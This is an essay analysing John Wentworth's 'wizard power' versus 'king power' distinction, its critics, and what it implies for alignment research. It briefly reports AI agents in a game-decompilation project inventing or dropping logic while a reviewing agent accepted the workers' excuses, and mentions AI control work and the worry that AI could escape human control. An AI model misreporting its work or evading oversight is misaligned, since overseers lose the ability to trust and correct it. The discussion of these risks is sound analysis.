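# John Wentworth's "Orienting Toward Wizard Power": power from skill and power over people

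## The post and the two kinds of power

"Wizard power" is what a person can do or make through their own skill and knowledge, while "king power" is what they can get done by directing, paying or persuading others. John Wentworth introduced the terms in May 2025 in a short essay, where he called most king power fake and urged readers to seek wizard power instead. Wentworth researches AI alignment, or how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. He publishes on LessWrong, a site where readers vote on and debate essays about rationality and AI.

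People have since used Wentworth's two terms in disputes about how to do AI safety research and who should do it. But he explained them mostly by example, and some of the examples are hard to reconcile.

### The essay

Wentworth's *Orienting Toward Wizard Power* (2025) opens with personal experience before it makes an argument. For months he had felt that some core part of himself was missing, and a few memories reminded him of it. One was the story of Benjamin Jesty, a dairy farmer who protected his family against smallpox in 1774, two decades before vaccination caught on and in the same year that smallpox killed the king of France. Another was a line from an older essay on knowledge as wealth, whose author cares little for giant yachts and wants a cure for aging, weekend trips to the moon and tiny genetically engineered dragons. Wentworth also remembered that whenever social rewards pulled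 him towards managing more people or growing an organization, part of him used to respond "no, it's a trap". He had once made a batch of RadVac, an open-source design for a self-made COVID-19 nasal vaccine, and he wondered what had happened to the person who did that.

Wentworth wanted a name for what was missing so that he could rebuild it and not lose it again. It had to do with power, but the kinds of power he could already name were the kinds that kings wield. He asked himself who would wield the other kind and came up with the wizard.

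In Wentworth's picture, a king mostly marches at the front of a parade with its own route. If he strays more than a little, the parade stops following him. If he asks for something that isn't already on the market, nobody knows how to get it for him, and he doesn't know what to tell them to do. The wizard's abilities are smaller and more solid. Wentworth's examples include welding, sewing, wiring a house, writing code, editing the genes of bacteria, and designing objects in computer-aided design (CAD) software and making them with 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines. He grants that real wizards "do not beat armies" and that a skill that solves one problem is often useless for the next.

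Wentworth also counts deep knowledge of case law or of how a bureaucracy works as wizard power, along with several social skills: nonviolent communication (a method for voicing needs without blame), circling (a group practice of talking about what people feel in the moment) and pickup artistry. One commenter criticized him for limiting wizard power to science and engineering, which he hadn't done.

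The second half of the essay is about small things. To the man who made RadVac, wizard power was as immediate as going out for milk, not an abstract goal. So Wentworth considered his toothbrush, whose bristles splay because he brushes hard. A wizard would make one that lasted. That would take some research into bristles, a one-off moulding job and basic CAD skills, which he had decided against learning in college and now thought he should have learned. An engineer who had spent two years designing toothbrushes warned him in the comments that this was unlikely to go well. Wentworth also wanted tailored trousers that survive a washing machine, and a water-cooled air conditioner, a type common in industry that nobody seems to sell cheaply to households. He also remembered an old dream of living in a warehouse with a wet lab, a machine shop and perhaps a small chip factory, which he hadn't thought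 about for two to four years.

After the trousers, he turned to LessOnline, a gathering for LessWrong readers and writers, and described the version he would be excited to attend. People would sew trousers, take apart and reassemble a small engine, or spend a day or two building a simple fusion device. They would also cram for the bar exam with no legal training, or read a full day's issue of the Federal Register, the US government's journal of rules and notices. Last, he wished for a community that could have produced its own COVID vaccine in March 2020 and finished a 100-person challenge trial, in which volunteers agree to be deliberately infected, by the end of April.

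By July 2025 the essay had 542 points and 146 comments on LessWrong, where Wentworth posts as johnswentworth. His next highest-scoring post since the previous October had 356 points. LessWrong's editors curated the essay, which means they selected it for wider promotion, and the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* carried a narration. Many commenters recognized themselves in it. A few offered a more mundane explanation of the missing part. One of them described a similar loss of drive in himself, read it as an untypical depression and recommended the antidepressant bupropion. In the long exchange about the drug that followed, a doctor warned that it could cause anxiety and seizures.

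### Power in one's own right

Wentworth gives the sharpest definition in the comments, where he writes that kings have power through "their ability to outsource to other people", whereas wizards "have power in their own right". He was correcting a commenter's proposal that kings have power over people and wizards have power over everything else. Under that proposal, a lawyer or negotiator could not be a wizard, because they work on people. Wentworth's definition allows it, since the distinction depends on who does the work.

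Another commenter, who would have preferred the name "artificer power", asked whether a strong or dexterous person has more wizard power than a weak or clumsy one. Wentworth said yes, so athletes count. Knowledge is the usual means to wizard power but not part of the concept. He also counted doctors, pilots, lawyers and special forces soldiers, and said that artifice is just the most developed branch of wizardry today.

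Lawyers are harder to classify than that list suggests. A lawyer may find the precedent that wins a case herself, but it has no effect until a judge applies it, and the judgment binds only because officials enforce it. A welder also depends on other people, such as those who run the power station. So "in their own right" can't mean "without depending on other people". The phrase works if it means only that the skill belongs to her, goes with her when she changes firms, and can be used without anyone taking her orders.

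Social skill is harder to classify. A very persuasive person gets things done through others, which is king power, but does so through their own ability, which is wizard power. Probably the best one can do is count the persuading as wizard power and what the persuaded people then do as king power.

The same split helps with Napoleon, whom a commenter put forward as a king who plainly did steer his parade, a kind of engineer who had turned France into a machine. His skill as a general was his own, but he relied on other people to march and die. In exile on Elba in 1814 he still had the skill but had lost nearly all of his power over people, and the next spring he used the skill to win much of that power back. He had both kinds of power, and his return shows how readily one can turn into the other.

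That commenter also invented Dave, who knows CAD, can program, and leads the team designing the newest iPhone. Apple decides what Dave creates, so the commenter concluded that he is closer to a bureaucrat, "high in 'king power'". That seems wrong on Wentworth's definition. Dave has wizard power because he can make things, and a little king power because he leads a team. He doesn't choose his goals at work, but neither term is about that. The example does show that someone can become a wizard and still not work on what they care about.

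Then there is money. The LessWrong editor who curated the essay noticed that Wentworth never lists it, and wondered whether wealth is part of king power or a third thing. He had dealt with this six months earlier, in *Three Notions of "Power"* (2024), which tells the stories of three people:

- Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, had *dominance*. Envoys made a show of submission to him, yet he often sent them home with gifts worth more than the ones they had brought. Dominance forms a ranking: if Bob backs down before Alice and Carol backs down before Bob, then Carol will in practice back down before Alice.
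- Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, had *bargaining power*. Facebook paid $1 billion for the company in 2012, when it had 13 employees, so Systrom presumably had a great deal of money and hardly anyone to command. Where many people trade many goods, everything gets a price, and each person's bargaining power comes down to a single number, their budget.
- Jesty had neither, and kept his family safe from smallpox. He had the power of *getting what you want*, which no single number captures, since knowing how to immunize a child doesn't convert into knowing how to reverse aging.

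The 2025 essay assigns both dominance and bargaining power to kings, so a rich person has king power. Wizard power develops from the third notion, and the essay reuses the example of Jesty to illustrate it. Wentworth conceded in 2024 that if markets supplied everything efficiently, money would be as good as the ability to get any particular thing oneself. The distinction therefore matters only for things people want but can't simply buy.

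### The person who builds by instructing AI

In 2026 people began producing impressive software without writing any of it, by telling AI agents what to do. This raises the question of whether that ability counts as wizard power.

Decompiling video games makes a good test because it used to demand a great deal of skill. Hobbyists reconstruct source code from a finished game. In the strict version, matching decompilation, the new code has to compile into a program identical to the original in every byte. A moderately sized game took a group of volunteers years. In October 2026, Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that Encounter, the pseudonymous administrator of the hobby's site decomp.dev, had announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. (Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* later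 described a less complete closure, with the public index gone and the records of existing projects kept.) "Anyone with an AI subscription", Encounter wrote, can now make a version of a game that runs at a basic level.

Taken literally, Wentworth's definition of king power doesn't cover directing an AI agent, because it refers to outsourcing to "other people". But he clearly does count it, since he spoke of "king power over AI" in a remark on alignment research. Yet he also counts the user of a computer-controlled cutting machine as a wizard, even though the machine does the cutting. The difference must be that the cutting machine follows a path somebody designed, whereas an agent works out its own path, and the person giving the orders may not know whether it was a good one.

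Maurice Heumann's *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026) describes three months of having agents rebuild a well-known first-person shooter. In the first month, three agents decompiled code and a fourth reviewed it, and they got through about 80% of the game. It launched, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable but wrong. The agents had invented logic in some places, dropped it in others, and replaced simple memory reads with lookups that were orders of magnitude slower. The reviewing agent let much of this pass, partly because it accepted the excuses that the worker agents had written in their comments. Heumann concluded that the humans had never properly defined "correctness". The project needed an automatic check that compared each rebuilt function with the original and returned a pass or a fail. In the end, 83% of the functions matched byte for byte, according to Tom's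 Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, which identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009.

That first month closely resembles Wentworth's parade, in that progress was visible and a leader was out in front, but the leader hadn't chosen the route and couldn't see it. To rescue the project, the humans had to supply an understanding of what a correct result would be. So it seems right to class instructing AI as king power whose value depends on how much wizard power the people giving the instructions have. Encounter drew much the same distinction. AI speeds the work up considerably when it has guidance, human input and code review. But people working without these raced to release barely functional ports of games that volunteers were still decompiling.

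The wizard power behind a result, however, sometimes belongs to people other than the person who finishes it. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the sudden run of successes to the pass-or-fail check that matching decompilation provides, to mature tools, and to groundwork that volunteers had spent five or six years laying. Somebody arriving in late 2026 could use all of it to finish decompiling a game while understanding rather little.

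A commenter under Wentworth's essay made a similar point about whether to learn CAD or hire someone who knows it. If the part is easy to describe, the commenter wrote, you can pay a person or have a language model produce the files. But if the design is still changing while you make it, having someone else operate the software gets in the way too much. Delegation works well to the extent that you can say exactly what you want, and you often learn that by making the thing.

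### Two attempts to tidy the concept

*On the Aesthetic of Wizard Power*, a December 2025 reply by a LessWrong writer, objects that king power is often real, since an autocrat's bullets kill. The two images must therefore differ in something other than whether the power is real. The reply is about the archetype of the wizard, so it uses films and fantasy novels as direct evidence.

The post ends up with two axes. One runs from power that others have *granted* a person (a bank account, a good reputation, a claim to the throne) to *intrinsic* power, which grows as the person becomes more capable. Wentworth admits that the border is unclear. For example, the password to a bank account could count as something you know or something you have.

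For the other axis the writer turns to *Army of the Dead*, a film in which a gang robs a vault under a Las Vegas full of zombies. Nearly everyone on the team is a fighter. The exception is Ludwig Dieter, a safecracker who has never fired a gun. The fighters differ in their specialities, but all of them together could not get the safe even slightly open, and to them what Dieter does may as well be magic. A warrior chooses reliably well among options that everybody can see, and that is *general* ability. A wizard has options that nobody else sees, thanks to ability that is narrow and very deep, or *arcane*. Narrower still is the *obscure*, specialized knowledge with so little use that no gang would recruit for it; the writer's example is pure mathematicians. Crossing the two axes gives six types:

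| | General | Arcane | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Granted** | Prince | Priest | King |
| **Intrinsic** | Warrior | Wizard | Sage |

The priest is the kind found in *Dungeons & Dragons*, whose learning works only because a god answers. The king is under "obscure" because what he knows, such as which courtier is good for which favour, is useless without the crown. Wentworth's line from king to wizard therefore crosses the table diagonally, changing both the source of the power and the type of competence. The writer thinks this is why the contrast confuses people.

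The diagonal is uncertain because the writer isn't sure that the king belongs in that column. If the king moves one place to the left, the line becomes vertical and Wentworth's single axis works. The table also shows what the definition from the comments covers. "In their own right" describes the whole bottom row, including warriors and sages, which fits Wentworth's list of soldiers and athletes. The arcane part, doing what looks impossible to everyone else, comes from the romantic associations of the word "wizard", not from the definition. The table is better for classifying lawyers, because the writer calls them warrior-priests, which allows for the force they borrow from the court.

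*79. A Taxonomy of Wizard Power*, a blog post from April 2026, mostly leaves kings aside and sorts the things that wizards do. The blogger counts seven aspects:

- *Fingersnaps* are feats that look impossible to an unprepared audience, stage magic above all.
- *Crafting* is making objects with surprising or closely tailored properties, and the blogger thinks it is the nearest to what Wentworth had in mind.
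- *Divination* is knowing or predicting what one seemingly had no way to know, as good forecasters do.
- *Naming* is finding the right word for a thing, or reducing a problem to a simpler one.
- *Taunting*, or nonbluffingness, is daring an opponent to try something when one really can answer it. Against nature it becomes a well-stocked bag.
- *Preparation* is the planning and gathering that nobody sees.
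- *Maintenance* is looking after one's tools, including one's own health.

This account is looser than the other two, as the blogger acknowledges. The only requirement is supposed to be that the result is real, yet the first entry is mainly about card tricks. The list also includes staring someone down until they back off, which is very close to what Wentworth called dominance in 2024 and attributed to kings. The list is better on the unglamorous side of skill, whereas Wentworth's essay describes a warehouse full of equipment without mentioning who maintains it.

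Wentworth also passes on two related ideas from friends. Artificer power is the ability to make tools and systems that run efficiently and repeatably with little upkeep. Cleric power is the ability to build strong ties, so that many people work together on one large task. A community would need a great deal of cleric power to make a vaccine in March and finish a 100-person trial by the end of April.

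## The argument for seeking wizard power, and the objections

Wentworth doesn't lay out his case as a formal argument, but it depends on four premises:

1. Social incentives, meaning the rewards of status, pay and approval, push people towards king power.
2. Most king power is fake.
3. Wizard power is narrow and hard to get in quantity, but it is always real.
4. For things that money can't buy, the bottleneck is knowledge. (A bottleneck is the scarce input that limits a result, so that adding more of any other input changes little.)

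If all four premises are true, most people are pursuing power over others, which will let them down, and neglecting the more dependable power that comes from skill. Someone who switches could then improve a great deal, because so few people have tried. None of the premises is silly, though Wentworth overstates at least two of them.

### Do social incentives favour kings?

In *Orienting Toward Wizard Power*, Wentworth writes that social incentives "almost always" push people toward power over others. One commenter's experience was the opposite. The commenter chairs a hobby association, which needs a legal entity for its finances, and the law requires that entity to have a chairperson. Nobody else wants the job because the other members would rather relax or practise their skills, and the commenter would happily hand it over to anyone who asked. The commenter finds that being the only person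 in a group with a particular skill, however, earns a lot of respect and admiration.

A hobby club is an unusual case because its chair does a king's work without being paid like one. Wentworth had discussed paid work in *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* (2020). Entrepreneurs, managers, investment bankers and property developers tend to earn a lot, and he predicted that a freelancer would usually make more money by getting better at finding customers than at the craft. So the premise looks right about pay. It is less secure about status and approval, which depend on the company one keeps. LessWrong readers may well give more of both to wizards, and the high score they gave Wentworth's essay on wizard power is some evidence of that.

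Wentworth extended the premise six months later in *Status Is The Game Of The Losers' Bracket* (2025). In a tournament, the losers' bracket is for players who have already lost. Wentworth uses the term for people who are nominally competing for a prize but have no real chance of winning it, and he thinks status games and office politics dominate there. His main example is the Forbes list of the richest people. He predicts that practically none of them got onto the list by climbing the hierarchy of a big company, and that they instead founded a company, inherited one, or both. Steve Ballmer, who joined Microsoft as an employee and rose to chief executive, is at least one prominent exception, but the general pattern is probably right.

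This goes further than the original premise, since it implies that the usual rewards mislead even people who only want to be rich. But it doesn't favour wizards, because founders get rich largely by raising money, hiring and persuading, which is king power on Wentworth's own definition. The Forbes list is a reason to found a company instead of climbing the ranks of one. A commenter also pointed out that most startups fail, while most middle managers probably end up in the wealthiest tenth of Americans. The corporate ladder is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who wants to be comfortable and has no wish to go to the moon.

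### Is king power fake?

Besides the analogy of a parade with its own route, Wentworth compares king power to a bank balance. Banks keep only a fraction of their customers' deposits and lend out the rest. This works because customers rarely all want their money at once, and because insurers cover the deposits if they do. The bank in Wentworth's analogy has no other depositors and no insurers, so the balance looks large but its owner can't withdraw it all.

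The two analogies support slightly different conclusions. The man at the front of the parade has almost no say in where it goes, while the bank's customer can withdraw small sums for years and only gets into trouble by asking for a large one. The bank analogy seems to fit most managers better, since they can move a deadline or hire someone but can't get much out of a staff that thinks the project is pointless. Their power is therefore limited and easy to overestimate, which is a weaker criticism than calling it "fake".

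Rulers are a harder case for Wentworth. One commenter objected that kings cause wars and collect taxes, and that even a leader who mostly follows the parade has more say in its route than anyone else. Another asked how to tell a king who imposed his values on a kingdom from one the kingdom picked because he already shared its values. Often one can't, but it helps to look at orders that served nobody's interests. A footnote in *On the Aesthetic of Wizard Power* mentions a gruesome killing by the Saudis that seems to have brought them no strategic benefit, and it is hard to see that as something that would have happened whatever their leaders wanted.

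The most awkward objection comes from Wentworth's own *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, where he infers that coordination is very scarce from how much people pay for it. When the US invaded Grenada in the 1980s, the army and the marines had incompatible radios, so an army officer who needed to reach the marines had to walk to a pay phone and call through Fort Bragg in North Carolina. Travel and communication have since become cheap, and a small firm can now sell to the whole world. But human brains have not become any better at dealing with thousands of people, so coordination limits more and more of what gets done.

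If that is right, much king power is a reward for a real service. In 2020 Wentworth read the high pay of managers as a sign that they relieve a shortage, and in 2025 he called much the same incentives a trap. He could reply that pay is a poor measure of usefulness. A reviewer of the 2020 essay suggested that coordinating people may also take credentials, land or legal privileges, and those are scarce for reasons unrelated to usefulness. Some coordination problems also need a wizard, as in Grenada, where the solution was a compatible radio. But neither reply shows that king power is "mostly fake". He can defend the narrower claim that a king can't get his followers to make something that none of them knows how to make.

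### Is wizard power always real?

Wentworth's RadVac project is the best test of this, because he published his results as he went. According to *Making Vaccine* (2021), he and his girlfriend spent about $1,000, including $850 on peptides, short pieces of the virus's proteins that should teach the immune system to recognize it. A company made the peptides to order, and Amazon supplied nearly everything else. The couple dissolved the ingredients separately, froze them, and shook two of the peptides with activated charcoal for three hours to bend them into rings. They then mixed everything and sprayed it up their noses. Wentworth had a little laboratory experience from college but needed hardly any of it.

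Finding out whether the vaccine worked was much harder, because commercial tests check blood, and an inhaled vaccine can produce immunity in the mucus of the nose and airways without producing any in the blood. Wentworth said in advance that a positive test would mean success, while a negative one would be only weak evidence of failure.

Both tests came back negative, as he reported in *RadVac Commercial Antibody Test Results* (2021). The couple had taken five weekly doses, but they gave blood the day after the fifth, too soon for the last two to affect the results. Because of a delivery delay, the first three doses contained only six of the nine peptides. The test looked only for antibodies to the virus's spike protein, and two of the three peptides from that protein were missing from those doses. So in effect the test checked for a response to a single peptide.

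By Wentworth's own numbers, a negative result was only weak evidence against the vaccine. He had given the vaccine a 75% chance of working, and about a 25% chance that most people would pass such a test after three complete doses. Suppose that 25% applied to him, and that only a working vaccine could produce a pass. The chance that the vaccine worked and he still failed the test was then 50%, and the chance that he failed for any reason was 75%. A negative result should therefore have lowered his confidence from 75% to 50/75, or about 67%. With peptides missing, he was less likely to pass, so his confidence should have fallen even less. He put it at 60 to 70%, then at about 70% because he had been congested for a day or two after each of the last three doses.

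Next he tried testing mucus at home. In *Another RadVac Testing Update* (2021) he describes nine runs of ELISA, a standard laboratory method. He coated small plastic wells with the peptides and added a wash from his nose. Any antibodies that recognized the peptides should have stuck to them and, after two more steps, turned the liquid blue. But the wells without peptides often turned blue too, apparently because something else in the samples stuck to the plastic. After he changed the procedure, two runs in a row showed more blue in the wells with peptides, and the second looked promising. Another run the next day showed no difference.

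A cruder test raised his confidence to about 90%. He sniffed the peptides in purified water, without the vaccine's other ingredients, and was congested for a couple of days, just as he had been after the vaccine. At a commenter's suggestion, he also sniffed plain water as a placebo control, and nothing happened. But he knew each time what he was sniffing, and commenters suspected a placebo effect or irritation from particles. Even an immune response to the peptides might not protect against the virus. In May 2022 he caught COVID, about 15 months after the RadVac doses and 13 months after a commercial vaccine. He had long since gone back to restaurants and daily train rides, and he called the benefit of RadVac ambiguous.

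These results don't show whether the vaccine worked, since Wentworth could easily have got any of them either way. He could certainly make a nasal spray, but he never found out whether he could make himself immune, which was the power he wanted. His description of wizard power as "always 100% real" therefore fits only his ability to make the spray. Without a good test, a wizard can be as wrong as a king about what they can do. Wentworth applied a stricter standard in 2021, when he wrote that an A+ response to the pandemic would have included checking that the vaccine worked, and that he doubted he would give himself better than a D.

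The toothbrush raises a different problem because factories only insert bristles at very high volumes, according to Nate Sharpe, the engineer who warned Wentworth about it. Around 2010 the minimum order was 100,000. Sharpe's team made one functional prototype, using bristles from shop-bought brushes glued in by hand, and the next step would have cost a couple of million dollars in custom tooling. The team never got its product to market. Wentworth only wants one brush, so gluing in bristles by hand might be enough. But he would still rely on a factory for the bristles, and it's not obvious that he could get tougher ones that way.

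One commenter also worried about play-acting as a wizard, by half-understanding several fields and starting toy projects that any expert could see were going nowhere. Wentworth seems to agree that this happens. When people recommended hackerspaces, he replied that many hobbyists have programmed for years, write terrible code and aren't improving, while someone who has done one summer internship with a proper software team writes much better code. That intern learned a wizard's skill inside an organization that somebody else had to build and run.

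### Is knowledge the bottleneck?

The line about giant yachts and tiny dragons that Wentworth quotes in 2025 comes from his own *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), which makes this part of the case more fully. He starts with examples of what powerful people can't do: the US president can't order a virus to stop replicating, and Jeff Bezos, then the world's richest man, can't buy a cure for cancer. There is probably some way to spend a billion dollars that would produce a cure in five years, and someone may know what it is, but Bezos can't tell that person from the thousands of others who wrongly claim to know.

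Wentworth compares money and power to nitrogen in the Haber process, which makes ammonia by combining one molecule of nitrogen with three of hydrogen. With tons of nitrogen and only a few grams of hydrogen, more nitrogen won't produce more ammonia. He thinks that once someone has plenty of money and power, whatever those can't buy becomes the limit. He put that point surprisingly low, at an income in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

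Louis XV, the French king who died of smallpox, could have paid any price to learn what the farmer Jesty knew. Jesty knew that cowpox, a milder disease, protects people against smallpox. But thousands of healers and physicians claimed to offer some protection. Louis had no way to tell that Jesty was right, and more money would only have let him try more of them.

This is the strongest part of Wentworth's case, though it depends on how hard the results are to check. Someone who knows nothing about locks can still hire a locksmith, because they can see whether the door opens. Protection against smallpox is harder to judge, since a person who stays healthy may just have been lucky. It might take decades to tell whether a treatment for aging works.

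A reviewer of the 2020 essay noticed that it makes a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that things money can't buy can become bottlenecks. The strong one is that, above some level of wealth, knowledge is the most common bottleneck or the only one. The chemistry analogy supports only the weak claim, because it doesn't show which input is the bottleneck, as hydrogen is in the example. That input could be time, trust, or permission from a regulator, though Wentworth expects that permission would largely follow once people knew the cure. It could also be coordination, as he argued in another essay that year.

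Even if knowledge is humanity's bottleneck, it doesn't follow that each person should acquire it. A commenter under *Orienting Toward Wizard Power* made this objection about the cure for aging, the moon trips and the dragons. The commenter agreed that these require new technology, but called it "absurd" to conclude that the best way to help is to learn every relevant science oneself. Surely people should specialize, and broad knowledge is mainly useful for deciding which problems deserve the effort.

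Wentworth, who had read a fair amount of aging research, still thought that learning all the relevant fields personally was the best way to make a cure more likely. He would say the same about the moon and the dragons, though somewhat less confidently. The commenter agreed that this might suit Wentworth, who is good at being a generalist and enjoys it. But the commenter thought most of the credit for curing aging would probably go to narrow specialists, and much of the rest to people who used general knowledge to direct the specialists, which takes management.

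Wentworth could be right if the missing step lies between fields, where no specialist is looking. He gives no evidence in the exchange that it does. His 2020 essay does give one good reason to learn broadly, because someone has to be able to tell which specialists are right. But a person who learns enough biology to pick the right specialists, and then funds or directs them, is using wizard power to become a better king. That looks like a sensible way to work on aging, though it doesn't follow the advice to "seek wizard power, not king power."

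### One person or many

Some objections don't target any single premise. One commenter suggested that wizards create things, while kings allocate them. Wizards mostly don't get in one another's way, so their results add up. Kings compete for the same followers, and beyond a small number, an extra king just moves power around. On this view, the strongest individuals are kings, but a civilization gains little from having more of them. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as a king who builds schools.

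This is a better reason to prefer wizardry than the claim that king power is fake, but it will only persuade people who care about civilization. Someone who simply wants power should try to become a king. A commenter on *Status Is The Game Of The Losers' Bracket* raised a good example, the physicists who worked out how to make nuclear weapons. They had knowledge that nobody else had, but they still didn't get to control the weapons.

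Managers don't fit well into the division between kings and wizards. Another commenter replied that nobody at the retailer Costco has a king's total authority, yet the decisions of its many managers add up to a supply network that farmers alone could never run. Someone in the thread also guessed that the number of kings needed grows with the logarithm of the number of wizards, which is very slow growth. This is true of the number of management layers, but not of the number of managers. If each manager can supervise ten people, 1,000 workers need 111 managers in three layers, and 10,000 workers need 1,111 managers in four. So a civilization that wants ten times as many organized wizards will need about ten times as many managers.

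One commenter argued that whether skill or leadership gets more done also depends on how much individuals differ in ability. If the best person at a task can do the work of *r* ordinary people, a leader who can get more than *r* ordinary people to do it will get more done. The commenter guessed that even the world's best unarmed fighter couldn't beat more than ten average men at once, and so would have no chance against an army. They thought most fields are similar enough that persuading or paying a team of smart people is easier than doing the work oneself.

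For some tasks, however, such as opening the safe in *On the Aesthetic of Wizard Power*, *r* has no limit because ordinary people can't do them at all. A king can hire a safecracker and quickly see whether the safe opens. He can't check a cure for aging that quickly, so there he is in the same position as Louis XV.

The most direct challenge came from a commenter who had done roughly what Wentworth wished for. The commenter belonged to a team that designed a shelf-stable vaccine against the omicron variant of COVID and, by the commenter's account, set a speed record for getting from its company's founding to a first human trial. As far as the commenter could remember, nobody on the team had run such a trial before. The commenter thought Wentworth was underrating the most important ingredient, brilliant people working together, and noted that many of his examples were group activities.

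Wentworth agreed that this was the dream, but he thought that focusing on groups was the main way people end up with no wizard power. When a task is hard, people can easily hope that someone else in the group will do it. If everyone does this, the members mostly pass the hard tasks to one another while telling themselves how valuable it is to work together.

He gave no examples, though they are probably easy to find. But his warning applies to groups in which nobody does the hard part, and the vaccine team evidently had people who did. Wentworth also needs such a group, since nobody can run a 100-person challenge trial alone. Finding out whether RadVac worked would also have required a trial like that, with a placebo and volunteers who didn't know which they were sniffing.

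## Alignment research: doing the work oneself or delegating it to AI

The commenter who called it absurd to learn every science relevant to aging works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and also had doubts about their own field. They liked much of *Orienting Toward Wizard Power* and were glad to have spent a lot of their twenties learning computer science and other sciences. They also saw something of the essay's attitude in Redwood's work. Redwood studies how someone deploying a powerful AI should use limited money, staff and tolerance for a worse service to reduce the risk that the AI pursues something its developers didn't intend. It looks for the measures that work best, whether or not they are politically acceptable or easy to explain.

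But the commenter thought that learning to make vaccines or use CAD software would clearly reduce their contribution to existential safety, the effort to prevent human extinction or a comparable disaster. Those skills have little to do with the strategies they work on.

### King power over AI

Wentworth accepted this and criticized the strategies instead. Having AI systems do most of the work of making later AI systems safe is "a prototypical king-power strategy", he wrote, with AI in place of human subjects. He saw a very high risk that this power would also be fake. AI adds a problem that kings don't have, because Wentworth expects dominance instincts to influence AI systems much less than they influence people, so a manager's sense of how employees behave won't carry over to AI.

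This is a good objection to any plan that relies on the AI being loyal. It has less force against Redwood's question, which starts from the possibility that the AI isn't loyal, because someone who expects the AI to go its own way and prepares for that has less to lose when it does.

Wentworth named several approaches that he considers closer to wizard power:

- *Ambitious interpretability* tries to understand the inside of a neural network thoroughly enough to tell what it represents and what it is aiming at.
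- *Agent foundations* is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, agents and optimization are. Wentworth's own work belongs here. AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, covers agency in things as different as *E. coli* bacteria and financial markets.
- *Expertise in regulation* means knowing how a bureaucracy works well enough to get effective rules out of it.
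- *Whole brain emulation* would reproduce a human brain in software, in enough detail that the software thinks as the person does.
- *Genetic enhancement of intelligence* would produce people better able to solve the problem, though they would have to grow up first.

Some of these approaches would take a lot of king power. Rules need inspectors and courts, and no one person, however skilled, is going to emulate a brain. But none of the approaches seems to require trusting an AI that nobody understands.

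Wentworth also suggested working out, at least as an exercise, how to carry out a "pivotal act" (a drastic step that stops anyone from building dangerous AI) without using an AI. One commenter could mostly think of ways to damage civilization until it could no longer build large data centres. The alternative was a demonstration of AI's danger as convincing as the use of nuclear weapons in 1945, but they didn't know how to produce one.

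Wentworth replied by supposing that the demonstration has already happened and the government has responded with measures strong enough to work, and he asked what those measures are. He asked what physically happens when a rogue group tries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can, and what happens when another group tries 20 or 40 years later, after better algorithms and chips have made it far cheaper. He wanted to know what each person involved does, what keeps them doing it for decades, what equipment they need, and what the annual budget and headcount are. Once someone has worked this out, he said, they should look for the smallest intervention that would make the same physical things happen.

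This exercise is useful because it tests whether an order would have any effect. A ban on dangerous AI, for example, does nothing unless particular people enforce it. The exercise also makes wizardry look less self-sufficient, since anything with a budget, staff and a 40-year life is an institution that somebody has to run.

The Redwood member answered that people at Redwood and at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, do think about this kind of question, though the commenter would quibble about how important some details are. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, its proposal for getting through the transition to advanced AI. The blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that "if anyone qualifies as wizards", these forecasters do.

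### Skill against resources

Alex Mallen, another commenter, also likes wizard power but doubts that it is the more effective way to gain real power. Wentworth's parade analogy depends on followers who can walk away, as workers do when they strike and soldiers do when they mutiny, so a ruler has to want roughly what they will put up with. Mallen pointed out that after AGI, leaders may no longer need to respect most people's values, because most people won't matter economically. Someone replied that they might not matter militarily either, since a ruler with a fully automated army needn't fear a mutiny. King power would then give a ruler far more real control than any past king had.

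Delegating alignment research to AI depends on the AI doing what it is told, which Wentworth doubts. If it obeys, whoever commands it can direct it almost anywhere. If it doesn't, they have replaced followers they understood with an AI they don't understand.

Mallen's other point holds even if Wentworth is right about obedience. If the worry is that AI will gain more wizard power than people and escape human control, people can't prevent this just by studying hard, because AI is gaining skill much faster than they can. To keep up, they would need institutions and resources, such as research staff, computers and money, which come from king power. Another commenter agreed, except if AI takes off extremely fast.

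The small size of Wentworth's own field shows the difficulty. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on it. Wentworth could reply that he isn't trying to outpace AI at everything. A handful of people might be enough if they are working on the problem that blocks everyone else's plans, as he thinks they are.

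A field that small needs its researchers mostly to specialize. The commenter who warned about play-acting as a wizard does agent foundations research, and keeps going partly by picturing it as mastering terrible truths in order to bind cosmic horrors. They add in a footnote that these aren't the sober reasons for doing it. They have dreamed since childhood of tinkering in many fields, but feel they lack the intelligence and stamina, especially if the world may end soon. They think it is more realistic to become an expert in a few domains, and that the state of the world unfortunately dictates which ones.

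Wentworth agreed elsewhere in the thread that people should choose their wizard powers strategically. So his view of how a safety researcher should spend their study time is close to the Redwood member's. They disagree about who should then do most of the research.

### The client who doesn't know what to ask for

Wentworth had made a fuller case against delegation in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. No expert could do this, and the client knows too little to see why. A dishonest expert would draw something that looked right and hide the flaws. An honest one might guess wrong about what the client needed, or the two might misunderstand each other without realizing it.

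If humans delegated alignment research to AI, they would be the client. Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether they will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model, like the ones he had in mind at the time, produces text likely to follow such a question on the internet. A colleague with interpretability tools confirms this, and the boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether they will be happy. Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler, but people still wouldn't know that anything had gone wrong, so they would lose the usual way of improving a method, which is to see where it failed.

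A more capable or more honest AI would therefore do little about what Wentworth considered the main bottleneck, the client's ignorance. Louis XV had the same problem with his physicians. Wentworth advised people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves, and he thought even partial understanding would help a good deal.

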